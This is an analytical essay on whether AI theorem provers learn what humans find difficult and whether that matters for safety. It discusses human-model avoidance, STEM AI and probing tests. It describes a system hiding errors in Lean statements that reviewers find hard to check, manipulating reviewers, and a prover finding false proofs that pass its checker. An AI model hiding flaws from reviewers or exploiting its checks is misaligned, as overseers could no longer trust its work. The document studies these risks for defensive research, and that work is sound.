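Comparing proofs of the same theorems rules out subject matter as an explanation for differences between them. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra prove each of the 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* in ordinary language from the definitions, axioms and earlier propositions. They compared each proof's citations with those in Thomas Heath's English translation.

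Their measure works like the raw overlap score for added points in geometry, with citations in place of points. Three runs of Opus had an average overlap of 0.68 with each other but only 0.37 with Heath. About 40 per cent of Opus's citations were to definitions and axioms, compared with 13 per cent of Heath's. For Proposition 18 of Book V, Heath's proof relies on three earlier propositions, while the AI proof works directly from the definition of proportion and shares no citations with his. Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer established propositions made almost no difference.

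The models reasoned more like Heath than these numbers suggest. Opus cited nearly twice as many items as Heath in total, so even if it had included everything he cited, its overlap would have been only about 0.53. An AI judge found a different route from Heath's in about 27 per cent of Opus's proofs, 35 per cent of Astra's and 7 per cent of Fable's. Most of the other proofs followed Heath's route in more or less detail than his.

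Still, the models' choice of citations differs consistently from Heath's, even though all three models learned from vast amounts of human writing, probably including translations of Euclid. Li and colleagues suggest that people cite established results to save effort, while a model treats every permitted citation alike. A system can hold information about how people write proofs without using it in its own, so unnatural proofs are poor evidence that a prover lacks information about people.

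A simple follow-up would be to have the same models predict which propositions Heath cited, using unfamiliar wording so that they can't recite his proof. If their predictions match Heath's citations much more closely than their own proofs do, the models have learned the human habit but don't follow it in their proofs.

Natural proofs are only weak evidence that a prover models human difficulty or reasoning. Ganesalingam and Gowers (2013), in *A fully automatic problem solver with human-style output*, built a program that solves elementary problems and writes up the answers much as a mathematician would. They based its design on a study of how people solve such problems, so it does represent human methods of reasoning, but it has no means of predicting which problems students get wrong. Aryal's five-token model is even simpler and tracks Mathlib's conventions using only counts of short token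 sequences.

Style alone can be weak evidence of whether a prover has information about people. Suppose that 80 per cent of provers with such information write unnatural proofs, and 95 per cent of provers without it do. If the two kinds of prover are equally common, finding that one writes unnaturally raises the probability that it lacks the information only from 50 to 54 per cent.

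## Whether knowing human difficulty is a safety-relevant model of human minds

Suppose careful tests show that a prover has learned something about which problems people find hard, beyond what mathematical hardness explains. Whether this matters for safety depends on why people wanted a system that doesn't model humans.

### Why human models might be dangerous

Kumar and Garrabrant, researchers at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out the concern in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They use "human models" broadly to cover both models of what people want or approve of and attempts to imitate human thinking. The latter would arguably include AlphaProof's training on Mathlib proofs.

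Their main argument is about audits. Suppose an AI system designs a transit network and people review the design before building it. If the system has no information about how people judge designs, a design that looks good to the reviewers is probably good. If it has learned what reviewers approve of, the design may look good only because of what the system has learned.

For example, suppose half of a system's designs are good, and reviewers approve 90 per cent of the good ones and 20 per cent of the bad ones. Then 82 per cent of approved designs are good. If the system learns to make bad designs that reviewers approve 80 per cent of the time, that share falls to 53 per cent, even though the reviewers are as careful as before.

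Lean's kernel is an unusually independent check on proofs, because information about people can't help a false proof get past it. But people still have to check the Lean statements, and such information could help a flawed one pass.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that a bug could leave a system pursuing the wrong goal, in which case they would rather the goal concerned puzzles than human preferences. A system with a good psychological model of people would also find it easier to hide its activity from them or manipulate them. They add that detailed models of people might be conscious or behave like agents inside the system, though they think the second possibility adds only a little risk.

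A system can have a model of humans that its designer didn't put there. Kumar and Garrabrant give theorem proving as an example of a task independent of people, but they also point out that even abstract puzzles contain information about whoever designed them. Olympiad problems are puzzles of this kind, so a prover trained on them is exposed to that information.

### STEM AI and later replies

STEM AI is a 2020 proposal to train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and to inspect its internals to check that it isn't reasoning about anything else. Such a system might be extremely capable in its field but much worse at tricking people. Probing a prover for human difficulty is one of the inspections the proposal would need.

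The proposal has some weaknesses. A model confined to mathematics could create another model that isn't. The system also couldn't help much with aligning other AI systems with human values, since its own safety depends on not modelling people. The strongest current provers aren't confined to mathematics, because they run on language models trained on much of the internet.

In a 2022 forum discussion of formal provers, *OpenAI solves some formal math olympiad problems*, one commenter thought this kind of research was harmful and should stop. Another considered it some of the best work on AI capabilities from a safety perspective, and cited STEM AI and *Thoughts on Human Models*. A third doubted that mathematics was so separate from the rest of AI, since proofs correspond closely to computer programs and a system that is good at writing proofs might soon be good at writing programs.

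Since 2019, supporters of avoiding human models have put more emphasis on oversight. With enough research, inspectors might be able to tell whether a system is reasoning about physics or about people. If systems were allowed to reason about people, inspectors would have to tell whether a system was trying to help people or manipulate them, which looks much harder. Banning human models would therefore give inspectors a better chance of detecting violations.

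The main objection is that such a ban also limits oversight. People's feedback on how a system reasons contains information about them. A kernel's verdict contains much less, but it covers only the result, so the system can develop reasoning that people struggle to follow.

Another objection is that the protection may be temporary. A more capable system could infer facts about people from things they made, including the names and organization of Mathlib's lemmas. If it pursued goals that required more resources, it would also have a reason to learn about the people who control those resources.

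A system also does not need a model of human minds to exploit a weakness in its training. NanoProof, for example, found false proofs, and nothing suggests that information about people helped it do so.

### Does any leak matter?

On the strictest view, any human-specific information that can be decoded from a prover counts against its developer's claim that it works in a domain free of human models. The difficulty information may be harmless, but its presence shows that the developer's precautions failed, and more information about humans may have entered the same way. For example, web pages that show which problems students find hard can also describe how students react when they are stuck or wrong.

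Suppose a developer is 90 per cent confident that a prover's training data contained no such information. Suppose also that a well-controlled probe gives a positive result for 5 per cent of clean systems and 80 per cent of contaminated ones. A positive result should then lower the developer's confidence to 36 per cent.

Kumar and Garrabrant give some support to a strict standard. They argue that if human modelling is a bad idea, it is best not to do it at all, and that developers should probably decide early whether to do it.

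Almost nothing people build would satisfy the strict view. A pocket calculator, for example, shows numbers in base ten, probably because people have ten fingers. Even Minimo's axiom files included a human hint about induction. The strict view is therefore better for checking a developer's claim than for judging how dangerous a prover is.

### Is a difficulty score too thin to be dangerous?

A difficulty score is one number per problem, averaged over many people. To manipulate someone, a system would also need to predict what that person believes and how they will respond, and have some way to influence them.

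Suppose 30 per cent of students solve each of two problems. On the first, most of the others give the same wrong answer, and on the second, most leave the page blank. The two problems have the same difficulty score, but anyone trying to mislead the students would need to know about the shared mistake.

Language models can write persuasive text for human readers, whereas a search-based prover only writes tactics for Lean to check. In *Import AI 414*, Clark describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than humans at steering people towards correct or false answers.

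However, a single number estimating how hard a statement is to check can be enough for a system to hide a mistake. Suppose a system translates theorems into Lean, and half of its statements are hard for people to check. Reviewers catch 90 per cent of errors in the easy statements and 40 per cent in the hard ones. They would then miss 35 per cent of errors placed at random, but 60 per cent of errors placed in hard statements. A system that could tell which statements were hard to check could therefore hide errors more often by placing them there, without any other information about the reviewers.

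A system that knows what humans find difficult would still need a reason to leave errors in its work, such as a reward for getting statements approved. Olympiad solve rates may also be a poor guide to what reviewers miss. It is therefore reassuring that a difficulty score contains little information about human minds when only the kernel checks a prover's work, but less reassuring when people approve the work.

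### How much information a correlation carries

Kumar and Garrabrant describe the audit problem in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If a prover's internal estimate and human difficulty are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, their mutual information in bits is

$$I = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 - \rho^2)$$

The last column below shows how often the estimate would put two random problems in the right order of human difficulty.

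| Correlation | Bits per problem | Pairs in the right order (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03 | 56 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 67 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 80 |
| 0.95 | 1.68 | 90 |

One bit of information would halve the standard deviation of the uncertainty about a problem's difficulty. A correlation of 0.5 reduces it by only 13 per cent, and a correlation of 0.8 by 40 per cent.

The partial correlation is the relevant measure of human-specific information. A raw correlation of 0.8 might leave a partial correlation of 0.2, in which case at most 0.03 bits per problem would be specific to people.

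The number of bits doesn't measure how much a prover has learned or what it can do with the information. An estimate that carries 0.21 bits about each problem carries 210 bits about 1,000 independent problems and 2,100 about 10,000, even though the prover is the same and may be relying on one simple rule.

A measurement in bits also doesn't show how easy the information is to use. A prover computes its activations from the problem statement, so after training they can't contain more information about that problem's difficulty than the statement does. Training can only make the information easier to extract. In the AMC study by Lugoloobi and colleagues, simple word counts from a problem's text gave a little over half a bit about its human difficulty, while the activations of one small Qwen model gave nearly one bit. The extra information was already in the text, but the word counts couldn't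 capture it.

Finally, some bits matter far more than others. One bit indicating whether anyone will review its next output could be more useful to a system trying to avoid oversight than thousands of bits about geometry problems.

### Whether the information can be used on people

On a third view, safety relevance should depend on whether a system uses the information, whether it generalizes beyond mathematics, and whether it represents people as agents with their own knowledge and goals. The case for this view is that harm comes from what a system does. A table of exam results contains information about people, but it can't choose an action or predict how anyone will respond to one.

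Training affects whether a system uses what it has learned. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that optimizing AI systems for downstream outcomes can produce goal-directed behaviour that nobody specified. Reinforcement learning also optimizes a prover for an outcome, but that outcome is whether the kernel accepts its proof. If developers also rewarded proofs that people rated as clear or interesting, information about the raters would help the prover earn reward.

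The weakness of this view is that it gives up the clear line that made avoiding human models attractive. Inspectors would again have to judge how a system uses information about people. A prover could also ignore the information today and start using it after further training, or after someone connects the prover to a chatbot.

Still, this is the best of the three views for judging a particular prover, because it leads to tests that a bare difficulty score can't pass.

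### Tests that go beyond difficulty

Researchers could test whether a prover's activations can be used to predict which wrong answer people give. AMC problems have five answer choices, so researchers could write a Lean version of each problem for each choice. They would train a probe on the four false versions to predict how many students chose each answer, then test it on other exams.

A problem's difficulty score is the same for all four wrong answers, so it would identify the most popular one 25 per cent of the time. With 200 problems, a result above about 31 per cent would be unlikely by chance. But some wrong answers are popular because they are close to the right one or appear halfway through the solution. The probe should therefore beat a predictor that uses those features, and do better on a prover trained with human text than on a matched prover trained without it.

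Another test is to predict how groups, such as school students and undergraduates, differ in which problems they find hardest. The Rasch model gives each problem one difficulty for everyone, so it predicts no such differences. A prover with information about particular kinds of people should help predict them. Researchers would need to look within each topic, because a prover might otherwise succeed just by separating the topics that schools teach from the ones they don't.

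This test needs very accurate solve rates. Suppose each group's solve rates would correlate at 0.95 if the group could be tested again, and the two groups' rates correlate at 0.9 with each other. If the two sets of rates vary equally, the reliability of the difference between them is

$$\frac{0.95 - 0.90}{1 - 0.90} = 0.5$$

Even a perfect prediction would then have a correlation of only about 0.71 with the measured differences.

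Researchers could use the Wason selection task to test whether a prover's information about human difficulty extends beyond mathematics. In this reasoning puzzle, people decide which of four cards to turn over to check a rule. Most fail when the rule is about letters and numbers, but many more succeed when it is about who is old enough to drink alcohol. The logic is the same, so the Lean versions could differ only in their names.

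If a probe trained on mathematics problems rates the letters-and-numbers version as harder than the familiar-rule version, the prover may have learned something about human reasoning that mathematical hardness can't explain. The prover may also just process familiar words more easily, so the test should include familiar rules that don't make the task easier for people. With neutral names, the two versions would be identical, so no prover could distinguish them.

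The most important test is a behavioural one that would vary the human text in provers' training and measure whether the resulting systems could exploit human reviewers. It could be modelled on *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which links the discussion of AI in a language model's training text to how aligned the model turns out to be.

Researchers could take two versions of NanoProof, one trained with human text and one without, and fine-tune each to pick the faulty Lean statement that a reviewer is most likely to approve. The reviewers' decisions would come from records of real people in one condition and from a program with arbitrary blind spots in the other. Suppose the version trained with human text needs 200 examples to learn the human blind spots and 2,000 for the arbitrary ones, while the other version needs 2,000 for each. The first version would then have learned something from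 human text that it could use against people.

This would show that the information is usable, but not that an ordinary prover uses it. To test whether it does, researchers would have to alter the relevant activations during normal proof search, with the controls described earlier, and see whether the prover behaves differently.

### What a negative result rules out

Suppose a probe for human-specific difficulty gives a partial correlation of zero on the equivalent of about 1,000 independent problems. The 95 per cent interval would exclude correlations above about 0.06, which corresponds to 0.003 bits per problem. But this limit applies only to what a linear probe can read from the initial proof state. The information might appear only later, after the prover has tried several tactics.

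With enough labelled examples, a more powerful probe can learn about human difficulty from the labels and find patterns that the prover never computed. Researchers can limit this by running the same probe on an untrained network, but no single probe is certain to find the information in the prover without learning it from the labels instead.

Researchers can at least measure how often a probe misses information that is there, by training some copies of the prover to predict human difficulty and testing whether the probe detects them. Suppose they initially put the chance that a prover holds the information at 50 per cent, and the probe gives false positives 5 per cent of the time. A negative result lowers that chance to about 10 per cent if the probe detects nine in ten of the trained copies, but only to 39 per cent if it detects four in ten. Deliberately trained copies may be easier to detect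 than a prover that picked up the information by accident.

Even if tests reliably showed that a prover doesn't model human difficulty, it might have learned other things about people, such as which notation reviewers misread. If the tests of wrong answers, group differences and transfer were also negative, the prover would be much less likely to already predict people well enough to manipulate them. It could still learn to do so from later training on conversations or human ratings, so developers would need to repeat the tests after any such training.
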